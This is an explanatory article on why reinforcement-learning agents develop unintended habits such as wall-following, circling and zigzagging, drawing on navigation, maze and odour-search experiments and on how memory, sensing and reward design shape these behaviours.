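# Unintended habits in reinforcement-learning agents, from wall-following to verbal tics, and the design choices that produce them

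## What counts as an unintended habit in a trained agent?

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a target in simulated houses, with a reward that favoured quick arrival. The agents reached the target about 95% of the time. They spent most of each attempt close to a wall, although a straighter path would have earned more reward.

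Reinforcement learning trains a program by letting it act and giving it a numerical reward after each action. Programs trained this way often develop habits that nobody asked for, such as keeping to walls, limping, turning in circles or favouring one side. A habit that looks like a defect may be one, or it may be a sensible response to a difficulty that the observer has overlooked. Telling the two apart takes a few concepts and some experiments.

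### Learning by trial and error

The agent is the learner that acts, and its environment is everything it acts on, such as a house, a maze, or a robot's legs and the floor under them. At each time step, the agent receives an observation from its sensors and takes an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward, which is a single number. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same observation, while a stochastic policy draws the action at random with set probabilities.

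Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards, usually with later ones counting for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If every step gives a reward of −1 and there are no other rewards, the policy with the highest return is the one that finishes soonest. The reward signal defines the agent's goal, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) puts it, but it leaves open much of how the agent reaches that goal.

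Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, used a learning method simple enough to follow by hand. Their program keeps a table with one entry, Q(x, a), for each pair of an observation x and an action a. The entry estimates the return from taking a on observing x. After each step the program computes an error, δ = r + γQ(x′, a′) − Q(x, a), which is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one based on the reward just received, r, and the entry for the next pair. It adds a small fraction of δ, typically a hundredth, to the old entry and changes the entries for other recently visited pairs by less. At first the agent takes a random action one time in five, to try actions the table does not yet favour. This share falls steadily to zero by the 200,000th action, after which the agent always takes the action with the highest entry.

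Larger systems replace the table with a neural network and adjust its weights instead of the table's entries, but the cycle of acting and correcting is much the same. The corrections depend only on the numbers, so an odd movement that does not lower the return can survive training as easily as a graceful one.

### When different places look the same

An environment is partially observable when the agent's inputs omit something it needs to know to choose well. This usually causes state aliasing (also called perceptual aliasing), in which two different situations give the agent the same input. In *Learning Mazes with Aliasing States*, Zatuchna and Bagnall collected 44 mazes from 63 machine-learning papers and counted aliasing as one of the two major problems in learning to solve mazes.

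Whether an agent can cope with aliasing depends on what it remembers from one step to the next. *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024) describes the general case as an agent with an internal state z. The policy picks an action from that state, a = π(z), and the agent then updates z using its old value, the action and the new observation. A memoryless policy acts on the current observation alone, so it must treat aliased situations identically. A recurrent network, such as an LSTM (long short-term memory) or a GRU (gated recurrent unit), keeps an internal state and can use what came before to tell two identical-looking places apart.

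Aliasing can reduce an agent's return by an unlimited amount. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proved this with a world of two states that look the same. In the first state, action A earns R and leads to the second; in the second, action B earns R and leads back. The wrong action loses R and leaves the agent where it was. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that could tell the states apart would earn 1 at every step, for a return of 10. A deterministic memoryless policy has to choose A always or B always, so at best it earns 1 once and then loses 1 at every later step, for a return of 1 − 9 = −8. Choosing by a fair coin toss at each step gives a return of 0 on average. Alternating A and B, which requires the agent to remember its last action, gives at least −1 + 9 = 8. The gaps between these returns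 grow in proportion to R.

No deterministic memoryless policy does better than the second agent's, though an observer who saw it repeat a losing move without end might suspect a fault in the training. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives a more everyday example, in which an agent looks for a printer in an office building where two stretches of hall look alike but require different moves. Every deterministic memoryless policy needs infinitely many steps on average. The best stochastic policy goes east with probability 2 − √2, or about 0.6, and west otherwise, which would look like indecision to an observer.

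Most aliasing is less dramatic. Loch and Singh trained an agent on a grid of 9 by 6 squares, with the goal in the upper right corner and a penalty of 1 for each move that didn't reach it. The agent senses only the eight squares around it. Its learned policy takes a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares, against 404 for an agent that knows its exact position. Just to the left of the goal, in a square that a wall cuts off from it, the agent steps left, away from the goal, although the short way round the wall begins with a step down. The square below has three walls to its right, and so does a square four steps beneath the goal, so the two give the agent the same input. The agent has to go up in the second square, so it goes up in both, and a step down would only bring it straight back. An earlier exhaustive search, of a kind guaranteed to find the best memoryless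 policy, also arrived at 416 steps, so the leftward step is not a failure of learning.

### Three marks of a habit

A habit is a behaviour that a trained policy shows consistently across episodes, that the designer did not intend, and that no term in the reward refers to. The word does not imply that the agent has urges or feelings.

Judging whether a behavior is consistent enough to be a habit requires knowing how often it would occur by chance. In a room of 10 by 10 squares, 36 of the 100 squares touch the outer wall, so an agent that moved at random would spend about 36% of its time beside a wall. Only a share well above that is evidence of wall-following, meaning movement along a wall for much of an episode. A single strange episode is not a habit, particularly during training, when the agent takes some of its actions at random.

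The second mark is that the designer did not plan the habit, whether or not it does harm. Wall-following, for example, can be an excellent way to get through an unknown building, so a designer might be glad to find it in an agent without having planned it.

The third mark, that the reward does not mention the behaviour, means only that no term in the reward formula refers to it. The reward may still reinforce the behaviour. A penalty of 1 per step does not refer to walls, but it will train an agent to follow them if that is the quickest method available to the agent. Whether a reward reinforces a behaviour depends on the environment and on what the agent can sense and do, as well as on the formula.

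### A room with one door

The room of 10 by 10 squares can serve as an exact example. Its door is at a random place in the outer wall, with all 40 places equally likely. The agent starts on one of the 64 squares that do not touch the wall. It moves one square at a time, north, south, east or west, and receives a reward of −1 for each step. It has no memory and senses only whether each of the four adjacent squares is wall, floor or door.

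All 64 interior squares give the same observation, floor on every side, so a deterministic policy must take the same action on all of them. If that action is north, the agent walks in a straight line until it meets a wall, which takes at most 8 moves. If it then steps back into the room, it goes north again and shuttles between two squares forever. If it pushes against the wall, it stays put. Only a step along the wall brings it to a square where it might find the door. The same reasoning holds at the corners and on the other three sides, where a step into the room would send the agent north again with part of the wall still unvisited, so the agent follows the wall all the way round.

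The edge squares form a ring of 36. The agent needs at most 8 moves to reach the wall and 35 more to reach the last edge square, so it gets beside the door in at most 43 moves. The average is about 22 moves, with 4.5 to reach the wall and 17.55 along it.

Counting the alternatives shows that the agent has no better option of this kind. Away from the door there are nine possible observations: one for the interior, four for the sides and four for the corners. With four actions for each, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies. Exactly eight of them find the door from every starting square, and all eight follow the wall. They differ only in which of the four headings the agent takes in the interior and which of the two directions it goes round the room.

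If the agent also receives the distance and direction of the door as input, it can get closer to the door with every move, even without memory. It needs at most 16 moves to stand beside the door, and 7.5 on average. Nothing else has changed, including the reward of −1 per step. Without the added input, the agent's best deterministic policy spends about four fifths of its moves going along walls.

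In a grid, many routes tie for shortest, and one of them runs to the door's wall first and then follows that wall for 3 moves on average. An informed agent may take that route because it is as short as any other. Memory would help the uninformed agent very little, because no search can inspect more than one new edge square per move and the circuit already does that. The uninformed agent is slower because it lacks information about the door.

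### Four possible causes and how to test them

To separate the causes of a habit, researchers change one thing, train a new agent from scratch, and check whether the habit disappears. Retraining matters because a policy has not learned to use an input it never received during training.

A habit may be the best available response to limited senses, memory or actions, as in the room with the door. One can test for this by supplying what is missing without changing the reward. Loch and Singh's results on a grid of 4 by 3 squares amount to such a test. The agent loses 0.04 per move, gains 1 at a goal in the upper right corner and loses 1 in a penalty square directly below the goal. One move in five slips sideways. The agent senses only whether there is a wall to its left or right, so three squares look alike to it. One of them is just west of the penalty square, so the best memoryless policy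 goes north in all three. In the upper left corner, this makes the agent keep bumping into the wall until a random slip carries it east.

That policy earns 0.024 per step. When Loch and Singh added the previous observation to the agent's input, the figure rose to 0.1124, and adding a second past observation did not raise it further. The gap is due to the missing memory, not to poor learning. The runs also used different learning step sizes, but Loch and Singh evaluated all 4,096 memoryless policies and all 1,048,576 policies that use one past observation, and confirmed that training had found the best of each kind.

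An agent can also develop a habit because the reward favors it, even when the agent has every sense and skill it could need. If a cleaning robot earns a point for each gram of dust, and dust gathers along the skirting boards, the robot will follow walls however well it sees. In this case the experimenter changes the reward, perhaps to points for floor area covered, and keeps the robot's inputs the same. Sometimes the habit earns more reward because of a rule in the simulator, for instance if collisions don't slow the agent down, and the experimenter changes that rule instead. When the reward as written favors something other than what the designer wanted, researchers call this reward misspecification.

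Some habits earn no extra reward. The eight successful policies for the room have the same average return, because rotating or mirroring the room converts any one of them into any other. The reward doesn't determine whether the agent goes round clockwise or anticlockwise, but a deterministic agent will do one or the other every time. Suppose an experimenter trains a hundred agents separately. If they split about evenly, chance differences in their starting weights or early experience are enough to explain each one's direction. If ninety go clockwise, something in the network or in how it outputs actions is biasing the choice, perhaps just a rule that breaks ties in favour of the first action on a list. The experimenter can test this by changing the network or the action output, for example by reordering that list, and training another hundred agents.

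Finally, training may have covered too few situations. If the door is at the eastern end of the north wall in every training episode, "north, then east" is the best policy even for the agent without memory, and it averages 9 moves, the fewest possible for any agent. But the agent never encounters that corner without a door during training, so when the door is elsewhere, it reaches the corner having learned nothing about what to do next. An experimenter can test for this cause by varying the door's position in training, after which the agent should learn the full circuit instead of the fixed route. In a related failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent remains capable in the new situation but pursues something other than the rewarded goal.

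The first and last of these causes are related. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) treats narrow training as an implicit form of partial observability, because the agent's experience does not determine which of several possible worlds it is in. In one example, the agent moves through a branching tree with the reward at the far left end in one world and at the far right end in the other. A deterministic memoryless policy takes the same path every time, so it collects only about half of the available return on average across the two worlds. A policy that visits both ends collects nearly all of it.

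A habit can have several causes at once, which makes any single test harder to interpret. An agent in the room that gains a door sensor might still finish its walk along the wall, because that route is as good as the others. An experimenter who checked only whether wall contact had vanished would wrongly conclude that the missing information had played no part. It is better to measure how much the habit declines across several training runs, and also to test the reverse change. If a lack of information caused the wall-following, removing the sensor and retraining the agent should bring it back.

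## Why does an agent that cannot see follow walls?

Wijmans and colleagues trained blind agents to navigate simulated houses to find out whether an agent that learns to navigate also builds a map of its surroundings in memory. They gave the agents no camera, microphone or sense of touch, so that the agents would have little besides memory to steer by. Each agent senses only its own movement, which gives it its position and heading relative to its starting point. It receives the goal as coordinates in the same frame, for example 5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start. The agents learned to follow walls as a by-product, and several of the experiments help to explain why.

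### Crossing an unknown house blind

Wijmans and colleagues used the Habitat simulator to train the agent in scans of 483 real buildings and test it in scans of 18 others. The agent's body is a cylinder 20 centimetres across and 1.5 metres tall. At each step it can move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. An attempt succeeds if the agent stops within 20 centimetres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. In the 1,008 test episodes, the goal is between 1.2 and 30 metres away, and the shortest walkable route is at least 10% longer than the straight line, so an obstacle usually blocks the direct path.

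The policy is a three-layer LSTM. At each step it receives the goal, the agent's position and heading, the previous action, and a signal that changes when the goal is less than half a metre away. Its memory is 3,072 numbers that start at zero in every episode, so anything it holds about a house must come from the current attempt. The general skill of getting through houses is stored in the network's weights, which training adjusted over about 2 billion steps.

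For each step, the agent receives a reward equal to the number of metres the step takes off the shortest walkable route to the goal, minus 0.001. A successful stop adds 2.5. If the goal is 10 metres away, the progress rewards add up to 10 on any route that reaches it, because the agent regains any reward it loses by moving away from the goal. Before discounting, a 20-metre path therefore earns only 0.04 less than a 10-metre one, for its 40 extra steps. Most of the incentive to take a short path comes from the discount factor of 0.99. With discounting, and ignoring turns, the direct path is worth about 9.9, while a path twice as long is worth about 8.0 if its progress is evenly spread.

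The agent completed 95.1% of test episodes, including some that took hundreds of actions and covered more than 25 metres. Wijmans recalled in Georgia Tech's *Like Humans and Animals, AI Agents Find Their Way Through Memory* that he first suspected a mistake in the experimental design.

The usual measure of efficiency is SPL (success weighted by path length). A failed episode scores 0, and a successful one scores l / max(p, l), where l is the length of the shortest route and p the length of the path taken. The blind agent's average SPL was 62.9%, or about 66% on the episodes it completed. A sighted agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of it, succeeded about as often (94.0%) but took much more direct routes, with an SPL of 83.0%. SPL may overstate the efficiency of an agent that has to find its way by touch, since turning on the spot does not add to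 the path length, as Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *ObjectNav Revisited*.

### Why the straight path is out of reach

Wijmans and colleagues found the wall-following surprising because the agent gives up reward by doing it, about a fifth of the return in the 10-metre example. But the agent can collect that reward only if it knows which straight paths are open.

*Habitat* (2019), the paper that introduced the simulator, includes a hand-written "goal follower" that only turns to face the goal and walks toward it. This agent reached the goal in 12% of the same test episodes. It had only 500 steps, but more steps would hardly help an agent that keeps pushing at the same spot on a wall.

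The traditional solution is the Bug algorithm, which Lumelsky and Stepanov published in 1987, inspired by how insects move. The agent walks straight towards the goal. When it hits an obstacle, it turns left or right and follows the edge around to the other side. In one standard version, it leaves the edge when it returns to the original line from start to goal at a point closer to the goal than where it hit the obstacle. It then heads for the goal again and repeats the procedure at the next obstacle.

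The algorithm needs no sight, but it has no good way to decide which way to turn. If an agent meets a 10-metre wall 2 metres from its left end, a left turn means following the wall for 2 metres and a right turn means following it for 8. Wijmans and colleagues gave their version an unfair advantage by supplying the better direction every time. It reached every goal, with an SPL of 46.0%.

The learned agent beat this by 17 points without any such help, so it must do more than follow walls by rote. It failed in about one episode in 20, while the hand-written rule never failed. The comparison does not show where the extra efficiency comes from. Practice probably accounts for some of it, since rooms and corridors have regular shapes that an agent can learn from 483 buildings, whereas the Bug algorithm treats every obstacle alike.

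Wall-following also requires very little memory, and an agent learning to navigate an unfamiliar building could hardly find a method that needs less. *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory* (2026) lists what several hand-written strategies must store to cross a grid maze. A plain wall-follower stores its current heading and whether it is following a wall. The Pledge algorithm, a refinement that determines when to leave a wall, also stores a preferred heading and a count of turns.

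It is somewhat unclear how strong the habit is. The paths that Wijmans and colleagues plotted clearly show it, but the researchers don't report what percentage of the time the agent spends near walls, or what percentage to expect by chance. Some closeness to walls is unavoidable, because houses have narrow corridors and even the shortest routes bend round corners and pass through doorways.

### A house the agent knows

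Wijmans and colleagues give two reasons for the habit. The agent cannot see, so it can locate obstacles only by bumping into them. Every house is also effectively new to it, even in training, when it visits the same buildings repeatedly. This is because its coordinates start afresh from wherever it begins, and it has no view by which to recognise the place.

An experiment tested the role of unfamiliar houses by training each agent in only one of three houses, with coordinates fixed to the building so that a given pair of numbers always marked the same spot on the floor. The network and training procedure were unchanged, and the agents were still blind. They learned to take almost perfect shortest paths, with an SPL of 99%, and did not follow walls. They reached the goal every time in the house they had trained in and never in a new one.

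Blindness alone does not make an agent follow walls. An agent trained in a single house with fixed coordinates can store the right move for each position and goal in its weights. Its position then gives it all the information it needs about nearby obstacles, so the environment is fully observable to it even without vision.

The experiment changed the number of houses and the coordinate system together, so it is unclear how much each contributes. An intermediate case would be an agent trained in one house with coordinates that reset each time. It could learn the floor plan but would still have to work out its position, and it might well use the walls to do so.

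Narrow training produced agents whose paths looked sensible but which were useless anywhere else, although it is odd behaviour that usually gets blamed on narrow training. The agent that moved oddly could cope with an unfamiliar house. A designer who compared their paths only in a familiar building would therefore pick an agent that fails in other buildings.

### Finding walls without touching them

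*Habitat* comes closest to a direct test of the role of sight. It compares agents that had different sensors but trained on the same task with the same reward. The blind agents collided far more often than the others, and their plotted paths run along walls. Agents with a depth camera collided least and took the most efficient paths. In the set of buildings that Wijmans and colleagues later used for testing, the agents with a depth camera had an SPL of 54%, compared with 25% for the blind agents.

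An ordinary colour camera made much less difference than a depth sensor. Agents with a colour camera collided less than the blind agents but more than those with depth, and their SPL was only 30%. Houses look very different from one another, so a network can easily learn the look of the training houses instead of where the free floor is. An added sensor helps only to the extent that the agent learns to extract the missing information from it. The pattern is what one would expect if the blind agents kept to walls because they lacked information about obstacles, although collisions measure wall-following only indirectly and the sighted agents also had extra network layers to process images.

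The same study makes it unlikely that wall-following results from too little training. Its blind agents followed walls after 75 million steps of training, and reached 35% of the goals in those buildings. The later agent also followed walls, although it had about 27 times as much training and four times as many steps per episode, and reached 95.1% of the goals.

To follow a wall, an agent has to register that it has hit one. The blind agent has no collision sensor, but it can infer a collision from its movement. The simulated motors and sensors have no noise, so a forward action should change its position by exactly 25 centimetres unless something is in the way. To check whether the agent's memory contains the result of this inference, Wijmans and colleagues froze the network, recorded the memory's 3,072 numbers as the agent walked around, and trained a linear classifier to tell from them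 whether the last action had led to a collision. A linear classifier only compares a weighted sum of the numbers with a threshold, so it can't do much of the inference itself.

In houses that were new to it, the classifier was right 98% of the time, and 96% of the time when it used only ten of the 3,072 numbers. When Wijmans and colleagues plotted those ten numbers for many steps, the points formed four separate clusters: one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves, and two for turns. Through training, the agent had learned to detect collisions from its record of where it had been and what it had just tried to do, although nobody had designed it to.

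They compare the 98% with the 50% expected from random guessing. That is a lenient baseline if collisions are rare, because always answering "no collision" would then score much higher than 50%. The clean separation of the clusters makes this less of a worry. A larger gap in the evidence is that a classifier can find information in the agent's memory whether or not the policy uses it. One could test whether the policy does by overwriting those ten numbers mid-walk and seeing if the agent loses the wall. As it stands, the detector explains how a blind agent can follow walls, and the comparison between sensors is better evidence about why it does.

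### How far back the memory goes

The memoryless agent in the room with one door could follow a wall because it sensed the squares next to it. The blind agent in the houses needs memory to follow a wall, because it has to compare its current position with its position a moment ago.

Wijmans and colleagues measured how much memory the agent needs by rebuilding its internal state at every step from only the last k observations. With k = 1, the agent hardly ever reached the goal. Performance rose with k and levelled off at about 1,000 steps, half the maximum episode length. In 1,000 steps the agent travels 89 metres on average, which would take 356 unobstructed forward moves, so it spends a large share of its steps turning and bumping into things.

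Limiting the memory of an agent trained without a limit may disrupt it in other ways, which would exaggerate the effect. Wijmans and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These agents did better than the one limited only after training at the same memory limit k, but the broad trend was the same. Even with a memory of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, they did not match the agent without a limit.

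A hand-written wall-follower needs to store only a few values. The blind agent benefits from remembering events from hundreds of steps earlier, so it must also use its memory for something other than following walls.

### A second agent with the first one's memory

In the most informative experiment, Wijmans and colleagues took an agent's memory at the end of its journey, copied it into a second agent, and gave the second agent the same starting point and goal. The second agent was also blind, and had the same sensors, network design, training procedure and reward as the first. It learned its own weights in separate training, always starting from the memory of an agent that had already made the journey. The tests took place in houses that neither agent had trained in, so any information about the layout that the second agent started with came from the first agent's walk.

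The second agent rarely followed walls. It took more direct paths, and its SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent and 84% for the best sighted agents at the time.

The memory contributed 13 of the 22 points, which is still a large effect. Wijmans and colleagues also trained second agents that started with an empty memory, and others that started with the memory of an untrained network that had been led along the same path. Agents with the real memory outperformed both controls by 13 points, which puts the controls at around 72%, 9 points above the first agent. About 3 of those 9 points arise because the second agent skips the episodes in which the first one failed. The other 6 have no obvious source. Since the untrained network's memory was no better than an empty one, the benefit depends on what the first agent had learned to store.

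Much of the improvement came from leaving out detours. Wijmans and colleagues went through 216 of the first agent's episodes by hand and marked every rough loop in its path. They found at least one in 62% of the episodes, and the average loop took 101 steps and covered 8.2 metres. Second agents with the real memory cut out far more of this wandering than the controls did. Part of the reason is that the first agent had largely dropped its failed excursions from memory by the time it arrived. When Wijmans and colleagues trained another network to read the first agent's past positions from its memory, the network was less accurate on the loops than on the rest of the path.

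The second agent also crossed floor that the first had never touched. In episodes where the first agent's path was less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path. That is little more than one forward step, so most of the shortcuts were small, such as cutting a corner where the first agent had walked along two sides of a room.

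### What the transplant proves

The second agent had the same reward, body and four actions as the first. If the reward alone favoured walls, or if the body and actions made walls hard to leave, the second agent should have followed them too. Together with the single-house test, the transplant makes a strong case that the first agent followed walls because it lacked information about the layout of the house. An agent can have this information without sight, either in its weights from long practice in one building or in its memory from an earlier walk, and in both cases the habit largely disappears.

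The case would be stronger if Wijmans and colleagues had reported how much time each agent spent near walls. They describe the second agent's lack of wall-following only from its paths. The most useful comparison would be between second agents with a real memory and second agents with an empty one, because they differ only in their memory. If the explanation is right, the ones with the empty memory should keep to the walls about as much as the first agent did.

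The memory evidently holds some crude spatial information, though it may not amount to a map. A stored list of good moves would also let the second agent skip the detours, but the memory worked equally well when that agent had to travel from the goal back to the start, which suggests it is more than such a list. Wijmans and colleagues could also train a network to draw a rough floor plan from the memory. On average, the drawn and real free space overlapped by 32.5% of the area that either one covered, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent. Some of the drawing's detail must come from what the drawing network had learned about houses in general. When the first agent had walked close to one wall, for example, the drawing often showed a second wall parallel to it, as if in a corridor. The explanation of the wall-following works equally well if the memory is only a good record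 of the route.

Remembering a house's layout helps only while the layout stays the same. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) compared agents that build maps from memory with simpler ones that either head for the goal or move at random. The map-builders needed as little as a twentieth of the steps to reach food, and their advantage grew with the size and difficulty of the environment. This held only as long as the surroundings did not change too fast and the agents were not too uncertain of their own position. If someone rearranged the house between the two journeys, the second agent would presumably have to follow the walls again.

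### Other reasons to stay near a wall

The simulator may have made wall-following easier than it would be in a real house. In the 2019 version of the task, an agent that walked into a wall at an angle slid along it instead of stopping, and *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) notes that sliding is on by default in Habitat. Wijmans and colleagues do not report which setting they used. Sliding could have strengthened the habit in the first agent, but it can't explain the difference between the two agents if both moved under the same rule.

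A different experiment shows that an agent can come to follow walls for a reason unrelated to missing information about the layout. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared live mice with reinforcement-learning agents in a hexagonal arena with obstacles, where each had to reach a reward without being caught by a robot. The agents trained in a simulated copy of the arena, where they gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for being caught. The paper classed a path as wall-following if more than 70% of it lay in a strip along the wall. The strip was a tenth of the arena's diameter wide and took up nearly two fifths of the floor. About 70% of the mice's paths met this standard and none of the agents' did, although mice and agents succeeded about equally often.

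The agents had trained in one arena, so their direct paths are consistent with the single-house test. Han and colleagues then multiplied the penalties in the agent's stored experiences by 200 whenever it relearned from them. The agent's senses and arena stayed the same, but it began to explore more widely and to follow the walls as the mice did.

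## How do memory and input choices change habits in other tasks?

The blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained rarely followed walls when they started with another agent's memory of the house. If blind agents follow walls because they lack information, changing what an agent can remember or sense should also change its habits in unrelated tasks, even when the reward stays the same.

### Searching for a smell

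The source of a smell is hard to find in moving air or water because the flow breaks the plume into scattered wisps. Much of the time the searcher senses almost nothing and has to use what it sensed earlier to decide where to go. Many insects zigzag across the flow until they find the smell again, a behavior biologists call casting.

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of a Flow-Assisted Casting Strategy for Olfactory Navigation*, trained agents to search in a simulated flow behind a cylinder, where swirls peel off from alternate sides. At each step the agent senses the strength of the smell, the direction in which it gets stronger and the local flow, and chooses how far to turn. It receives a bonus for moving towards stronger smell, a penalty for time taken and a reward of 3,000 for reaching the source. No part of the reward is for zigzagging. The source and the starting point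 vary between episodes, so the agent cannot memorise a route.

The policy is an LSTM, and Zhao and colleagues varied its memory by training it on fixed-length excerpts of past searches. From excerpts of five sensor readings, the network cannot learn that a reading from ten readings ago matters now.

In the most unsteady flow, agents trained with five and ten readings each ran 1,000 trials. Both zigzagged. The five-reading agent made rapid, small zigzags, with typical turns of about 30 and 72 degrees, and reached the source in 0.2% of trials. The ten-reading agent reached it in 84.7%. Where the smell was faint, the ten-reading agent mixed small corrections of about 9 degrees with sharp turns of about 135 degrees, which produced widening sweeps. Where the smell was stronger, it went nearly straight. It also moved sideways in step with the flow, which helped it along, whereas the five-reading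 agent's sideways speed stayed about the same regardless of the flow.

The pattern held across other flows, swimming speeds and sensor rates. As memory lengthened, the sharp turns grew from about 45 degrees to between 100 and 170, and the small corrections shrank from about 45 degrees to about 10. The success rate was close to zero with fewer than six readings in memory, peaked at around ten and then slowly declined. At the peak, agents found the source in 50–60% of trials under the hardest conditions and in about 99% under the easiest.

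To explain the peak, Zhao and colleagues adapted a model of an animal that has lost a trail and sweeps a widening sector to find it again. In the model, average speed towards the source is proportional to [ln(n/N) / n^γ]^(1/(1+γ)), where n is the number of readings in memory, N is the number of sweeps and γ sets how fast the agent's uncertainty about direction grows with distance. The speed is zero at n = N and highest at n = N·e^(1/γ). With N = 6 and γ = 2, the peak falls at 9.9 readings. They estimated N from the same results, which makes the match weaker evidence for the model. They also note that shorter excerpts give the learner more varied training data, so part of the decline at long memories could come from the training method.

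*Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind* (2026) varies memory while largely avoiding this problem. Its agents remember only how long ago they last detected the smell and an estimate of the wind direction averaged over a set time. The learned policy is a small table, so there are no excerpts to lengthen. Agents with a long wind memory still learned search paths of a different shape from those of agents with a short one.

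Limited memory therefore affects how an agent moves even far from walls, but the resulting habit isn't necessarily a good way to cope. Wall-following got the blind agents to their goal 95% of the time, while the small zigzags almost never worked. Loch and Singh searched for the best possible policy on their small grids, but Zhao and colleagues did not do this for a five-reading memory, so a better policy may exist.

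### What the walls look like

In the Morris water maze, a standard test for rodents, an animal swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a hidden platform. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a square version with the platform always near the south-east corner. The agent senses the colour and distance of the walls within a field of view of about 57 degrees, and it has a small GRU for memory. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the platform within 200 steps and nothing otherwise.

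Liu and Borisyuk changed only the landmarks, keeping the reward, body and network the same. When each wall had its own colour, the agents learned to go directly to the platform almost every time. When all four walls had the same colour, the corners looked alike, and an agent could only try them one by one. About 25% of paths were then direct, 25% went to one wrong corner first, and 50% circled the pool, which matches the chances of the platform being in the first corner tried, the second, or one of the last two.

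The number of identical corners predicts how often agents circle, which is strong evidence that missing information can cause circling. The proportions are approximate because Liu and Borisyuk sorted the paths with an image classifier. It agreed with their own labels about 80% of the time, and over 90% when it only had to separate purposeful routes from circling and from agents that were stuck.

In another version, the only landmark was a small poster on the north wall. Early in training, many agents circled at a fixed distance from the walls, on a path likely to cross the platform. Direct routes and corner visits later replaced much of the circling, but some agents still relied on it at the end of training. Missing information cannot fully explain why they kept circling, because an agent can tell the corners apart by turning until it sees the poster and then remembering which way it is facing.

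### Information that an agent has but does not use

Liu and Borisyuk then gave the network an auxiliary task, an extra prediction to make during training. Depending on the run, it had to predict which wall the agent was facing, which quarter of the pool the agent was in, or whether a left or a right turn would bring the agent to face north sooner. Training corrected these predictions, but the agent never received the right answers as input, and the reward stayed the same.

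With these multiple-choice questions, circling almost disappeared by the end of training, and many agents hardly circled at any stage. Their final policies were also faster, but early in training more of the agents were stuck near their starting points and had not even learned to circle. Questions with exact numerical answers, such as the distance to the platform, mostly made no significant difference to performance. Liu and Borisyuk suspect that these questions were too hard to learn from.

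The agents without auxiliary tasks had the same senses and the same amount of memory, so they could have learned the direct routes too. Liu and Borisyuk updated the agents' weights after every 1,600 steps. When they used 3,200 or more steps per update, agents reached good policies without auxiliary tasks. Smaller batches make each update noisier, particularly when rewards are rare. Some agents seem to have found circling early, because it is easy to learn and works fairly well, and then to have kept doing it because noisy updates didn't lead them to a better policy.

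Extra memory can also go unused. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) compares agents that receive only the current observation with agents that also receive several past ones, in a control task that hides part of the state. The two kinds performed almost identically, and no agent beat the best memoryless policy. Performance depended more on λ, a training setting that controls how much the learner relies on the rewards it received versus its own estimates. At λ = 0.99 both kinds came close to the best memoryless policy, and at λ = 0.9 both fell well short. In an earlier implementation with a shorter training run, the agents with past observations did better at λ = 0.9, so the finding may be sensitive to such details.

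This complicates the test of supplying what is missing and retraining the agent. If the habit persists, the agent may not have learned to use the new input, so the experimenter should check for that before ruling out the explanation.

### Loops and revisits

Foraging needs memory over much longer periods. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) built a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares in which an agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. Food patches run out and refill slowly, and every episode takes place in a new world. The agent gets no reward for exploring. At each step it receives 0.5 if its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that is below.

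Agents with a GRU still explored in an orderly way. They walked in loops out from their starting point and back, each in a new direction, and gradually widened the loops until they had covered most of the world. They then began to walk directly between the food patches they had found. In a later summary with the same title, *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) write that they had not expected this and discovered it only by analysing paths tens of thousands of steps long.

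Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues froze the trained networks, put the agents in new worlds, and logged every position, action and memory state. They used a clustering program to sort the agents' movement into short, medium and long range, based on step size and turning angle over seven steps. Short-range movement was most common near food, and medium-range movement often coincided with predators. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to 7,978 choices that five agents made about which food patch to return to. The agents strongly preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, their source of food. They were slightly less likely to choose patches where they had encountered predators. The evidence for the widening loops is less exact, since it consists mainly of example paths that resemble those of ants and bees.

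When Simmons-Edler and colleagues replaced the GRU with a network without memory, the agents often got trapped in small local loops and died much sooner. An agent without memory cannot tell that it has just been somewhere, so it is likely to leave by the same route as before, whereas an agent with memory can choose a new direction.

The network that produced the widening loops also had an auxiliary task of predicting the agent's position relative to its starting point. A linear decoder could read the agent's position from the network's memory, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. Without the auxiliary task, the decoder did no better than chance and the agents performed worse in large worlds, but their movement patterns hardly changed. Either the loops don't need a record of position, or the network stored one in a form the decoder could not read.

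The field of view also affected how the agents searched. Agents that could see only the squares in front of them travelled farther from their starting point earlier in training and often searched small areas more densely. The reward curves did not show these differences.

Early in training, the agents with the full view and a GRU stayed still near their starting point for long periods. This habit ended abruptly after about 20,000 rounds of training. The default settings also remove the network's smallest weights at that point, so this pruning may partly explain the timing.

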